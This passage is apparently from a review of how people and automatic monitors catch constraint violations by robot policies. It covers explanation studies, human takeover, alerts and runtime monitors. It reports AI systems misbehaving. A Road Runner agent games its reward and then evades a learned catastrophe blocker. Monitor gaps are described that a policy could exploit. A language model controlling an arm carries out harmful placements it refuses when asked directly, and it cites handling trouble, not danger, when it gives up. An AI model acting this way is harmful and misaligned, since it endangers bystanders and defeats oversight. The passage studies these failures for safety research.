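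The study has no group that only watched the agents play, so it doesn't show whether any of the explanations helps more than watching a rollout. The most successful explanation was itself a recording of the agent's behaviour. The survey also didn't check participants' attention after the introductory questions, some participants said they were confused, and the agents sometimes played badly even when judged by their own goal. Better instructions and stronger agents might raise all four scores.

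### Picking out a flawed agent

Olson and colleagues gave people a task much closer to an audit and got a far better result. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens, but masked the ship from one agent's view. This agent still learned to score about as well as the normal one, so the score did not reveal the flaw.

The 60 participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a malfunction and which of four objects it could not see. Next they went through 20 screens, ten for each agent. Each screen showed a moment from the game, a second picture in which the agent would supposedly act differently, and the differences between the two in red. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. The program added up the ticks in a chart for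 each agent, and participants answered the same two questions again.

For half of the participants, a neural network generated the second picture as a counterfactual state. For the other half, the program searched 25 million recorded moments for the most similar one in which the agent had chosen another action.

| | Found the flawed agent, before | Found the flawed agent, after | Named the flaw, after |
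|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Recorded moments | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

Nobody in the group shown generated pictures had named the flaw correctly before seeing the explanations. The final difference between the groups, 27 against 14, is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the fall from 19 to 14 in the group shown recorded moments could well be. The paper says in one place that both kinds of picture significantly helped people find the flawed agent, but this is inconsistent with its counts for the recorded moments.

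The generated pictures revealed the flaw. In the flawed agent's pictures, the aliens and shots changed but the ship never moved, because its position made no difference to what the agent did. Recorded moments differed from the original in many ways at once, and sometimes the ship had moved too.

Huber and colleagues later fed these generated pictures back to the two agents, which chose the action each picture was meant to produce only 17% or 18% of the time. The pictures were therefore poor evidence of what would change an agent's decision in a particular situation, but they still showed people which object the agent ignored.

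Other features of the experiment made the flaw easier to find than it would be in an audit. Participants knew that one of two agents was blind to one of four objects. Several said the chart of their own ticks had helped, and a display of pictures alone would not include that chart. Olson and colleagues also adjusted a training setting for the flawed agent's pictures to make the changes easy to see. An auditor who didn't know which agent was flawed would not know which agent's pictures to adjust.

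Similar pictures could expose an arm that ignores people. If the program never has to move or remove the person to change what the arm does, an auditor should suspect that the person has no effect on it. The pictures would be less useful for an arm that reacts to people only at 0.3 m, because the person would change from picture to picture, as with a safe arm.

### Understanding a strategy and judging it

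Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states help people understand agents that can see the whole game but were trained for different goals. They trained three Pac-Man agents, one to hunt ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to avoid ghosts. Participants saw five moments from each agent's play, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and named the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Participants who saw only these moments scored an average of 0.8 out of 3. The average was 1.18 for those who also saw counterfactual states generated with Olson and colleagues' method, and 1.65 for those who saw ones generated with a new method. The difference between the first and last groups was significant (p = 0.001).

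The groups may not have been equally diligent. Each began with 30 people, but after exclusions the analysis covered 30, 28 and 23. Some people could be excluded because they never looked at the counterfactual pictures, but this rule could not apply to people who weren't given any.

Participants then chose which of two agents would survive longer and which would score more. Neither kind of picture helped. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing correctly also takes knowledge of the game. For instance, people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can score highly by catching ghosts. An auditor may have the same difficulty, because they can know that the arm pays attention to people without knowing how close it will come when someone leans across the table.

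The paper also compares its result with two earlier studies that used a similar task. Saliency maps did not help people more than the selected moments alone. People did somewhat better with a display that breaks the expected reward down into its parts, scoring 60% of the maximum. However, designers have to build this breakdown into the agent and its reward function from the start.

### Finding out why something went wrong

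After a robot violates a constraint, somebody has to work out what led to the violation. Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether their counterfactual action sequences teach people to do this. They showed 60 participants ten crashes of a simulated car on a highway. One group learned which earlier action to change and what to do instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Participants then saw nine new crashes without explanations and said which action the car should have changed and how.

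The first group identified the right action in 42.59% of cases and the second in 42.22%. If each group had 30 people, which is consistent with these percentages, the first group gave one more correct answer than the second, 115 against 114 out of 270. The group that had learned what to do instead was no better at saying how to prevent the crash, with 17.03% correct against 18.5% for the other group.

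That group still rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence in its understanding of the car (p = 0.034). Gajcin and Dusparic call the rise in confidence worrying. The evidence for the rise is moderate, because they ran eight one-sided tests on such ratings and don't mention correcting for multiple tests. None of the results would remain significant under the strictest correction.

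The experiment doesn't show that the explanations were worthless, because both groups had some kind of explanation and may have learned from it. People also had to apply what they had learned to new crashes from memory, whereas an investigator could run the program on the crash being investigated and then judge whether its answer was right.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, kept the explanation on the screen while people worked, and it made a large difference. A world model is a network that predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. The researchers also trained a second model that works in reverse. It takes the action the agent should have taken and the result that action would have had, and generates a picture of the surroundings in which the agent would have chosen that action.

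The agent was a simulated robot that had learned to make coffee in a kitchen where nothing ever moved. The researchers then removed, moved or obstructed an object, and the robot failed or wasted time. The 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the robot had expected. All participants were asked to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

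| Change to the kitchen | With expected scene | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant for each change, and the people who had the extra pictures took no longer. This is good evidence that showing what an agent expected helps people diagnose a failure. In the hardest case, the missing object wasn't needed for the coffee, and almost nobody without the pictures realised that the robot depended on it.

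The researchers made the task manageable in several ways. They deliberately trained the robot to cope with only one layout, and one of the four snapshots showed the moment it first went wrong. In practice, an investigator would have to find that moment. The world models also learn from the same experience as the agent, and Singh and colleagues warn that the models' predictions may be poor for scenes unlike those in training. The explanation also starts from the action somebody thinks the robot should have taken, so someone must already have noticed the failure.

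### Letting people choose what to look at

None of these displays helps an auditor follow up a suspicion about a situation that hasn't come up yet. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a query tool for a simulated car. The user describes a clip through menus, and the tool retrieves matches from recordings of the agent. Users improved with practice but tended to ignore constraints.

An experiment tested whether the query tool helps people find faults in cars that changed their behaviour after a particular event. A car might drive normally until it was in the second lane and below another car on the screen, and from then on try to collide with other vehicles. Such a fault is harder to find than generally bad driving because most clips look fine. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for the event that triggered the change. Eight used the query tool,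 and five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

In the first task, participants chose the trigger from a list of four events. All eight people with the query tool found it, six of them as soon as they asked for clips of that event. People with the selected clips had to watch each one and work out whether any of the listed events occurred in it. They said they based their answers mostly on which events they had seen most often.

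In the second task, participants learned that the car sometimes tried to collide with others, watched two examples and proposed a trigger for this behavior. Six of the eight people with the query tool changed their answers after testing them, and four of the six ended up with a better answer. Only one person with the selected clips changed her answer, and her new answer was worse. Three of the five replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one.

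These results come from only 13 people, so they are closer to a set of observations than to a measurement. An author also sat with each participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made people more careful. But the reason for the advantage is plausible. Someone who suspects that the cup-clearing arm behaves differently when it holds a kettle could ask for every clip in which it holds one near a person. A single clip of a violation would settle the question without anyone having to trust a model's account of the agent's reasons.

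Users can search only the recorded behaviour, and only in terms that an expert has built into the menus. In a separate usability study, people asked for control over the car's speed and its distance from other cars, neither of which the menus offered. An auditor would need distance to check the half-metre rule. Users also have to think of the right situation to search for, although Amitai and colleagues suggest that existing explanations could help by pointing to behaviour worth exploring. A user who already knows what should never happen could instead write that down for a program to check.

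### Asking people whether they understood

Many studies of explanations measure only what people say about them, and many don't involve people at all. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a study with users. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it well, without testing whether it served its purpose. Ratings also depend on who answers and how the researcher words the questions.

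They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation. For finding faults, they suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, choose its goal from a list, identify its next intermediate goal, or say what would have to change in the scene for it to act differently. They still see ratings as useful for recording what people prefer, which matters if people won't use a tool they dislike.

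In these experiments, people's ratings of explanations did not reliably match how much the explanations helped them. The people who learned from action sequences gave higher ratings but diagnosed crashes no better. In the Pac-Man study, people without counterfactual pictures were more satisfied than people with the older kind of picture (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5), even though they understood less about the agents' strategies on average. Satisfaction and accuracy rose together only in the coffee experiment, so an organisation that chose an explanation by its ratings would have done well in just one of the three cases.

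Trust is an especially poor guide for an auditor. Participants who saw what the coffee robot had expected reported significantly more trust than the others (p = 0.034), although every video showed the robot failing or working inefficiently. The questionnaire asked about "the tool", so they may have been rating the explanation rather than the robot. Mishra and colleagues present it as a success that their visual answers promoted trust and understanding better than text did, but more trust in an unsafe policy would be harmful.

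### From goals and actions to violations

Measuring people's performance helps only if the task resembles the one that matters, and none of the tasks that Gyevnar and Towers recommend involves detecting a broken constraint. Identifying the agent's goal is the least similar. A robot arm that passes 0.4 m from someone's face on its way to the sink has the same goal as one that goes around them, so an auditor can correctly say that the arm is clearing the cups without knowing whether it obeyed the half-metre rule. People's failure to recognise an agent that is trying to die is more worrying, because it suggests that they may overlook even behaviour that is harmful throughout. But Ms. Pacman players often die in ordinary play, so a death there is weaker evidence of a bad goal than a collision in a kitchen would be.

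Predicting actions is closer to catching violations, because someone who knows where the arm will move next can compare that with the limit. But average accuracy, like Bharadhwaj's audit score, hides the cases that matter, since a person could predict nearly every step correctly and still miss every violation. Gyevnar and Towers also note that agents can take thousands of actions to reach a goal, far more than anyone could review one at a time.

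Asking what would have to change for the agent to act differently is the most promising of these tasks for catching constraint violations. For example, asking whether a robot arm would still take the same path if a person were not there checks whether the policy responds to the person. The Space Invaders experiment showed that people can use such evidence to find something an agent ignores. They would still need to measure the distance between the arm and the person to find out whether the arm responds too late.

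Researchers could adapt the goal test to ask about constraints directly. They could train several cup-clearing arms, some with a penalty for coming within half a metre of a person and some without, and ask participants whether each arm ever breaks the rule. Some of the arms would need to be safe, because the Space Invaders, highway and coffee experiments always had a fault to find and so couldn't measure how often an explanation leads people to reject a sound policy. One group should watch ordinary rollouts for the same amount of time instead of seeing explanations, because a good explanation has to produce more accurate answers than either watching rollouts or guessing.

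## Do supervisors notice a violation in time while the robot is running?

An auditor can replay a clip, but a supervisor watching a robot at work has to notice a change, judge whether it will lead to a violation, decide whether to interrupt, and operate the control before the robot reaches the limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that this takes 1.5 s, with 0.6 s for noticing and 0.3 s for each of the other steps. A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.75 m in that time. To keep it 0.5 m from a person, the supervisor has to start responding while it is still 1.25 m away, even if the arm can stop instantly.

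In the earlier example, the distance between gripper and person fell from 1.2 m to 0.8 m to 0.4 m at one-second intervals. At that speed, the gripper crosses the half-metre limit after 1.75 s. A supervisor who needs 1.5 s to respond must start by 0.25 s, when the gripper is still 1.1 m away and may look the same as in a safe rollout where it later turns aside. By the second reading, only 0.75 s remains. The supervisor must therefore either stop many safe approaches or stop some dangerous ones too late. Halving the arm's speed to 0.2 m/s helps, because it then covers only 0.3 m in 1.5 s.

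Much of the evidence on how quickly people take over comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and later when they were using a handheld device. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request or no request. In many of these experiments, the driver is alerted when it is time to take over, so the results measure the response to an alarm. Someone supervising a robot that gives no alarm also has to notice the problem.

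### When the person decides to take over

Human-gated systems rely on the person to notice violations unaided and decide when to intervene. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used such a system to train a policy to steer a car between stationary cars on a two-lane road. When the human driver judged that the car had entered an unsafe state, they took control by turning the wheel, steered back to safety and pressed a button to return control. The policy then learned from the driver's actions during these recoveries.

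An older method, DAgger, switches control between person and policy by a weighted coin toss at every step. Kelly and colleagues argue that this makes the controls feel delayed and leads people to overcorrect. Their method gives the driver uninterrupted control, which improves the driver's corrections but doesn't help the driver notice danger. They note in a footnote that their method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. In their test with a real car, the obstacles existed only in simulation, and a separate safety driver monitored the vehicle at all times.

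Other systems use the same arrangement with robot arms. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) presents Sirius, in which an operator corrects the robot while it works and the policy learns from the corrections. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which an operator takes over during training with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for 3D movement. HIL-SERL's policies reached near-perfect success rates on most tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on physical robots.

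These results show that human corrections can help a robot learn a task, but they don't show that the operator noticed every dangerous moment. HIL-SERL rewards the policy only for completing the task, and a success rate doesn't count violations along the way. A low-level controller also limited what the arm could do while it tried random actions, so the operator was not the only protection.

Developers of these systems recognise that monitoring is a burden. *Robot Learning on the Job* names the mental effort of monitoring and controlling the robot as a problem for future research. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that such systems generally still rely on the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to intervene. In its approach, a second learned agent decides when to intervene and makes the corrections, with human takeover as a backstop. This leaves the operator with less to do, but they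 still have to notice whatever the second agent misses.

### What prompts people to step in

Supervisors may see a violation and not intervene if they respond mainly to other signs of trouble. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) analysed when people intervene and how much their corrections help. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across the 24 runs.

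To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task. Its value estimate V(s) is high when the robot is close to success. Progress over the last k steps is the change in this value:

progress = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times, but it had made less progress recently. People tended to step in after the value had levelled off or fallen, and this pattern held for every participant and task.

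The researchers used this to build a model that flags a likely takeover whenever recent progress falls below a threshold. On data not used to build it, the model identified 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the latest action. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. Random guessing at the true intervention rate scored about 8% on both measures. Stalled progress therefore helps predict when people intervene, but it leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

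The instructions may also explain part of the finding. Participants were told to intervene when the robot's behaviour looked unsuccessful or its progress insufficient, so stalls were among the things they were looking for. They weren't asked to enforce a safety limit.

The corrections were often poor. According to the reference policy, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from success than when it started. The comparison may somewhat underrate the corrections, because the reference policy can undervalue a workable alternative, such as grasping an object from the other side. Still, when a supervisor notices a problem in time, the safest response may often be to stop the arm rather than steer it.

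The study did not test this, but its results suggest that supervisors may miss a violation when the robot is making good progress, because they usually respond to stalls. The cup-clearing arm that passes 0.4 m from someone's face gets steadily closer to the sink, so a supervisor watching for stalls may not intervene. An arm that safely waits for the person to move does stall, and the supervisor may react to the delay by taking over and pushing it forward.

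People may do better than this, because a gripper near someone's face is more alarming than a slow gripper in a simulator, and the drivers in the HG-DAgger experiment took over specifically because they judged the car unsafe. An experiment could test the inference by varying progress and safety independently. Some rollouts would break the distance limit while moving quickly towards the goal, and others would stall at a safe distance. Supervisors would be told only to enforce the limit, and their takeovers would show how much they still relied on progress.

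### Blocking every unacceptable action

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked people to enforce absolute limits. A human overseer watched a program learn to play a video game and saw each action before it took effect. If an action was catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty.

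The researchers set a different limit in each of three Atari games. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the ship must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, the character must not die on the first level. After about four and a half hours, a network trained on the overseer's decisions took over blocking actions from the overseer.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the programs committed no catastrophes, whether the person or the network was overseeing them. This is the best evidence here that live supervision can enforce a limit completely, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The overseers were two of the paper's authors, and they slowed the games down to give themselves time. The forbidden outcomes were easy to see, and changing one action at the last moment was enough to avoid them. A robot arm carrying a heavy load may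 need to start braking well before it reaches the limit.

Road Runner was harder. The program learned that it could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the network learned to block the usual way of doing this, but the program then learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer instead. The researchers checked the 20,000 frames used to train the network, found mistakes in the human labels and spent 20 minutes correcting them. After they retrained the network, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. The overseers were experts watching a slowed-down game, but they still made mistakes that affected the result. The paper doesn't say whether they had missed catastrophes or blocked safe actions.

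Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time this kind of supervision takes:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time a person spends on each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the network, and ρ is the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones. In Pong, t was 0.8 s, N was 120 and ρ was 166, so C was about 4.4 hours.

As the policy improves, supervisors have to watch for much longer to collect examples of attempted catastrophes. Once the program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the program might need 100 million frames just to reach all the dangerous places, the authors estimate that supervision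 would take at least a year.

At 0.8 s per observation, the same figures mean that the untrained program attempted a catastrophe about every two minutes, while after training the supervisor would wait an average of 22 hours for one. A supervisor of a good robot policy would similarly watch for a long time with almost nothing to do, then have a second or two to respond.

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Later research suggests that such declines occur partly because people who seldom see a signal come to demand more evidence before reporting one. A double jump is much less striking than a near-collision, so Mackworth's results can't predict how many violations a robot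 supervisor would miss. But they do give reason to doubt that someone who supervised successfully for four hours with frequent catastrophes would do as well over weeks with hardly any.

### When the robot asks for help

Alerts in robot-gated systems mean the person doesn't have to watch constantly, but they help only if the program can detect trouble. In Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues' *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot signals for help when a situation is novel or risky.

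To measure novelty, the program trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the human demonstrations and compares the actions they choose. Copies that have seen many similar situations usually agree, so a large disagreement suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. Risk is the estimated chance of failing at the task:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action a in situation s, with later success counting for less. The program calls the supervisor if novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It returns control to the robot when the robot would act much as the supervisor is acting and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, so that control doesn't keep switching.

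The supervisor chooses how often to be interrupted. For a target rate of 1%, the program sets each threshold so that only 1% of the situations the robot has already visited exceed it. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, the program called for help because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%. This keeps the workload predictable, but the number of alerts depends on the supervisor's availability rather than on the amount of danger. If 5% of the situations the robot has already visited were dangerous, a 1% target would leave most of them without an alert.

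The definition of risk is a more serious problem for constraints, because it covers only failure at the task. Hoque and colleagues give moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth as an example of a familiar situation that still requires precision. Their formula would assign this a high risk if the robot was likely to fail to deliver the food, but not if it was likely to scrape the person's cheek and then deliver the food. Similarly, if the cup-clearing arm has often passed 0.4 m from a seated person and always reached the sink, the situation is neither novel nor risky, and the program does not alert the supervisor. Wan and colleagues list ThriftyDAgger among the methods that assess safety or constraints, but it detects a violation only when the violation also makes the situation unfamiliar or threatens the task.

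Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, try to learn from people when to issue an alert. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, predicts what the robot's cameras are about to show and checks the prediction in two ways. One check measures how much the predicted scene differs from scenes the system has already recorded. The other looks for situations like those that came just before human takeovers. After an alert, the person watches the robot and decides whether to take control.

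People supervise every run in the first round and afterwards watch only when the system alerts them. The researchers retrain the policy and the checks after each round, and loosen the checks for tasks that need fewer takeovers. With this help from people, the robots completed more than 95% of their tasks in both simulated and physical tests. Five operators took part. The researchers say the system suits slow tasks in which a person can easily correct a mistake by remote control.

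A system that learns from takeovers is also affected by the violations supervisors miss. If nobody intervenes in the first round when the arm passes too close to a person, the system records those moments as normal operation, and they become more familiar the more often they happen. In later rounds the system is unlikely to raise an alert, so nobody is watching when they happen again. If people mostly intervene when progress stalls, the system will mostly learn to predict stalls. This too is an inference, but the paper's test of the alerts could not have exposed the problem, because it measured how well they matched one operator's interventions.

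A drop in human interventions can mean that the robot needs less help or that the failure detector is missing more violations. *ARMADA* (2025), which combines automatic failure detection with human control, reports that the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. Only an independent check of the rollouts that weren't flagged could distinguish between the two explanations.

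### Supervising several robots

Alerts become more attractive when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated arms placing rings over pegs. Under three robot-gated systems, participants played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. Under HG-DAgger, they had no card game and watched all three robots, choosing when to take over. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

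| System | Who decides | Takeovers | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Estimated fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game | 5.2 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 4.0 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 4.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 5.4 |

People completed almost twice as many tasks with ThriftyDAgger as with HG-DAgger, even though they were also playing a game. The authors think participants struggled to monitor several robots at once with HG-DAgger. A comparison with a single robot supports this, since both systems succeeded in all 20 test runs with human help. Having the robot ask for help is not enough by itself, because SafeDAgger also does this, yet it interrupted people most often and had the worst results. With only ten participants, the exact differences are uncertain. The study measured completed tasks,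 so it doesn't show which system would help people catch more constraint violations.

The last column applies a standard formula for how many robots one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person spends helping it after that. If a robot can work alone for 60 s and then needs 15 s of help, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can handle, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While the person helps one robot, the other four work alone. Helping those four takes 60 s, after which the first robot needs help again.

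Each fan-out estimate in the table is the number of actions the robots took on their own divided by the number the person took, plus one. This is only a rough substitute for measuring neglect time. HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger have almost the same fan-out, even though people had to watch all the time with HG-DAgger and were free to play cards with ThriftyDAgger, because the fan-out formula counts the time people spend helping robots but not the time they spend watching them.

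For the same reason, fan-out does not account for violations that raise no alert. An arm that clears every cup but passes too close to someone every few minutes never seems to need help. Its neglect time is long, so the formula gives a higher number of robots that one person can supervise.

In the five-robot example, the supervisor is always controlling one of the arms and looks only at that one, so nobody watches an arm while its policy is controlling it. With three such robots, the supervisor spends 45 s of every 75 s helping, which leaves 30 s for watching. If they divide this equally and watch one arm at a time, they see each arm for 10 of the 60 s it spends working alone. They would be looking at the right arm for about one in six brief violations, and would still have to notice each one in time to stop it.

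## Which checks can be handed to automatic monitors?

A person who supervises three arms can watch only one at a time, but a monitor can read the distances for all of them at every step. It can check only constraints someone has written down in terms of quantities the robot can measure.

### From a written rule to a verdict

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, each with a safety rule separate from the task's goal. In one group of tasks, the arm has to close a jar and carry it to a marked spot. The jar must stay on the table until it is closed, because lifting an open jar could spill its contents. It must also never fall or tip over.

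Before the run, a program translates each part of the rule into an automaton, which is a small set of states with instructions for moving between them. The part "on the table until closed" needs three states: waiting, released and violated. At each step, the monitor converts the simulator's measurements into true-or-false statements, such as "the jar is closed", and uses them to determine the next state. The automaton stays in "waiting" while the open jar is on the table. If the jar closes, the automaton moves to "released", and this part of the rule no longer restricts the arm. If the jar leaves the table while open, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

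| Step | Jar on the table | Jar closed | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | waiting |
| 2 | no | no | violated |
| 3 | no | yes | violated |
| 4 | yes | yes | violated |

This run ends with a closed jar on the table, so a check of the final scene would find nothing wrong.

The rule does not require the arm to close the jar eventually. If it did, the monitor could not report a violation at any step, because the arm might still close the jar later. Peng and colleagues therefore use only safety rules whose violations happen at a definite step, and check separately whether the arm completed its task.

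### When violations happen

Peng and colleagues tested three pretrained policies as supplied and four that they had trained further on safe demonstrations of these tasks. The monitor recorded violations but let each run continue. Among the further-trained policies, between 6% and 21% of each policy's successful runs contained a violation. In one group of tasks, the arm had to put a lid on a container before moving it. One policy completed 11 of 90 runs under the standard conditions, and 9 of those 11 broke the safety rule.

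The monitor also shows when each violation happened. Peng and colleagues measured this as a share of the time left in the run after the arm first touched a relevant object. The weakest policies typically broke the rule within the first 5% of that time. For two stronger policies taking objects from a stack, the median violation came at 25% and 28%. Those runs could last 210 seconds, so the median violation may have come almost a minute after first contact.

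Measuring when violations happen relative to first contact matters because some policies are slow to touch anything. In the cabinet tasks, one policy's violations happened as soon as it touched something, which was 40% of the way through the run.

A single verdict at the end of a run doesn't show when a violation occurred, even if it correctly reports that one did. The timing affects what kind of supervision could work. If a policy knocks things over on contact, the supervisor has to stop it during the approach. If it usually fails midway, the supervisor has more time, but may have stopped expecting trouble by then. Someone reviewing recordings who knows when the violation occurred can watch a few seconds of video instead of three and a half minutes.

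Preventing a violation requires a forecast. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish monitors that use only past measurements from predictive monitors, which also estimate what will happen next. Wan and colleagues describe how to allow for forecast errors by measuring how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose the monitor forecasts that the gripper will stay at least 0.65 m from the person for the next two seconds, and 95% of earlier forecasts were off by at most 0.2 m. The true distance could then fall to 0.45 m, so the monitor raises an alarm. The 95% figure holds only if the new runs resemble the earlier ones, so someone has to measure the errors again after retraining the policy or rearranging the kitchen.

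### What the monitor has to measure

Even with a simulator's exact measurements, a monitor's verdicts depend on thresholds that someone chose, as in *SafeStage*. In *ManiGuard*, liquid counts as spilled when more than 15% has left the container. A container of liquid stops counting as upright when it tilts more than 15°, while some dry objects can tilt up to 45°. No policy broke the rule in any run of the tasks where the arm takes an object from crowded tableware. The policies may have handled the objects carefully, but a dry teacup could also tip by 40° and right itself without the monitor recording a violation.

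Peng and colleagues tested three policies on a real arm, where a human operator judged the runs because the monitor could not read a physical scene. They compared 12 settings, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs in each. Success rates in simulation and on the real arm were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were not (r = 0.09). The low correlation for violations may be partly due to the change from monitor to human judge and to the scenes, which matched only approximately. Even so, an auditor could not have used the simulated violation rates to estimate the physical ones.

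Automatic monitoring is harder when the input comes from cameras. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that turning images into true-or-false statements requires additional learned programs, which are often slow, unreliable and poorly matched to the intended meaning. The paper proposes comparing the current scene with reference scenes in a network's internal representation, and writing temporal rules about how similar the two are. This avoids converting the scene into exact positions, but the rules no longer have a readable threshold like the 0.5 in □(d ≥ 0.5).

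A monitor can allow for small measurement errors by raising the alarm at a greater distance. If measured distances may be wrong by up to 0.1 m, an alarm at 0.6 m catches every approach closer than 0.5 m. It may also flag safe approaches at a true distance of almost 0.7 m. No margin helps if the camera does not detect the person.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Peng and colleagues warn that a "safe" verdict means only that the run broke none of the rules they had written. If the cup-clearing arm's monitor measures distance only from the gripper, it will pass a run in which the arm's elbow hits someone.

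A language model can write the missing rules, but someone has to check them. Wan and colleagues describe Code-as-Monitor, in which a model generates the checking program. The system tests whether the program runs, but not whether its constraint matches what the task requires. A mistaken rule can easily miss violations and leave a record that shows none. For example, if the robot records distances in centimetres, a search for values below 0.5, meant as metres, will miss a gripper that comes within 40 cm of someone. Running the monitor on a deliberate violation would reveal this mistake.

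Training a policy to satisfy a monitor can make such gaps more dangerous. The arm might learn to keep its gripper away from people while swinging its elbow towards them. Wan and colleagues suggest also scoring the policy with checkers that were not used in its training. If the training monitor's score rises by 0.20 but the other checkers' score rises by only 0.05, only a quarter of the apparent improvement shows up on the other checkers.

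### Does a cheaper verdict tell people less?

Wan and colleagues survey roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and group them by whether the judgment comes from people, written rules, trained models, or signals that the policy or its prediction model already computes. They compare the groups by availability, meaning how easily, early and often judgments can be made, and by credibility, meaning how much one can infer about task performance from a high score. They conclude that credibility falls as availability rises. They base this on a comparison of published systems and did not test them all on the same runs.

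Checks based on a policy's own signals need very little computation and can run at every step. But they mostly measure whether the behaviour seems reliable or resembles the policy's training data, so, like ThriftyDAgger's measure of novelty, they may miss a violation that is common in that data.

The monitor in *ManiGuard* fits the claim less well. It gives a verdict at every step, and these verdicts reveal more about safety than a single check of task success. This exception is consistent with the survey, according to which written rules can take little effort to apply and still provide strong guarantees when the rules and measurements are right. Most of the work is then in writing the rules and obtaining the measurements. The claim is therefore more useful as a warning about learned scores than as a general rule about automatic checks.

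The survey also points out that researchers usually test automatic checkers against human labels but rarely report how often those labels are wrong. When a monitor and a reviewer disagree about a distance in a video, the reviewer may be wrong.

### Asking before the robot moves

Some intentions are hard to write as formulas. "Don't put anything where it could hurt a child" depends on knowing that children reach into toy baskets and may mistake tablets for sweets. A language model encodes some of this knowledge, but may not apply it when choosing the robot's next movement.

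In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, control a low-cost robot arm. The three tasks were to put unlabelled vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter, and a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 runs, five per task, and completed it in four. It could give up if the goal was unachievable, but whenever it did, it cited trouble handling the objects rather than the danger.

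Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each run and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times, and it agreed to all 15 harmless instructions, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. While controlling the arm, it mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls, according to the available records of its reasoning. In one of these, it planned to consider safety and dosage before proceeding but never did so.

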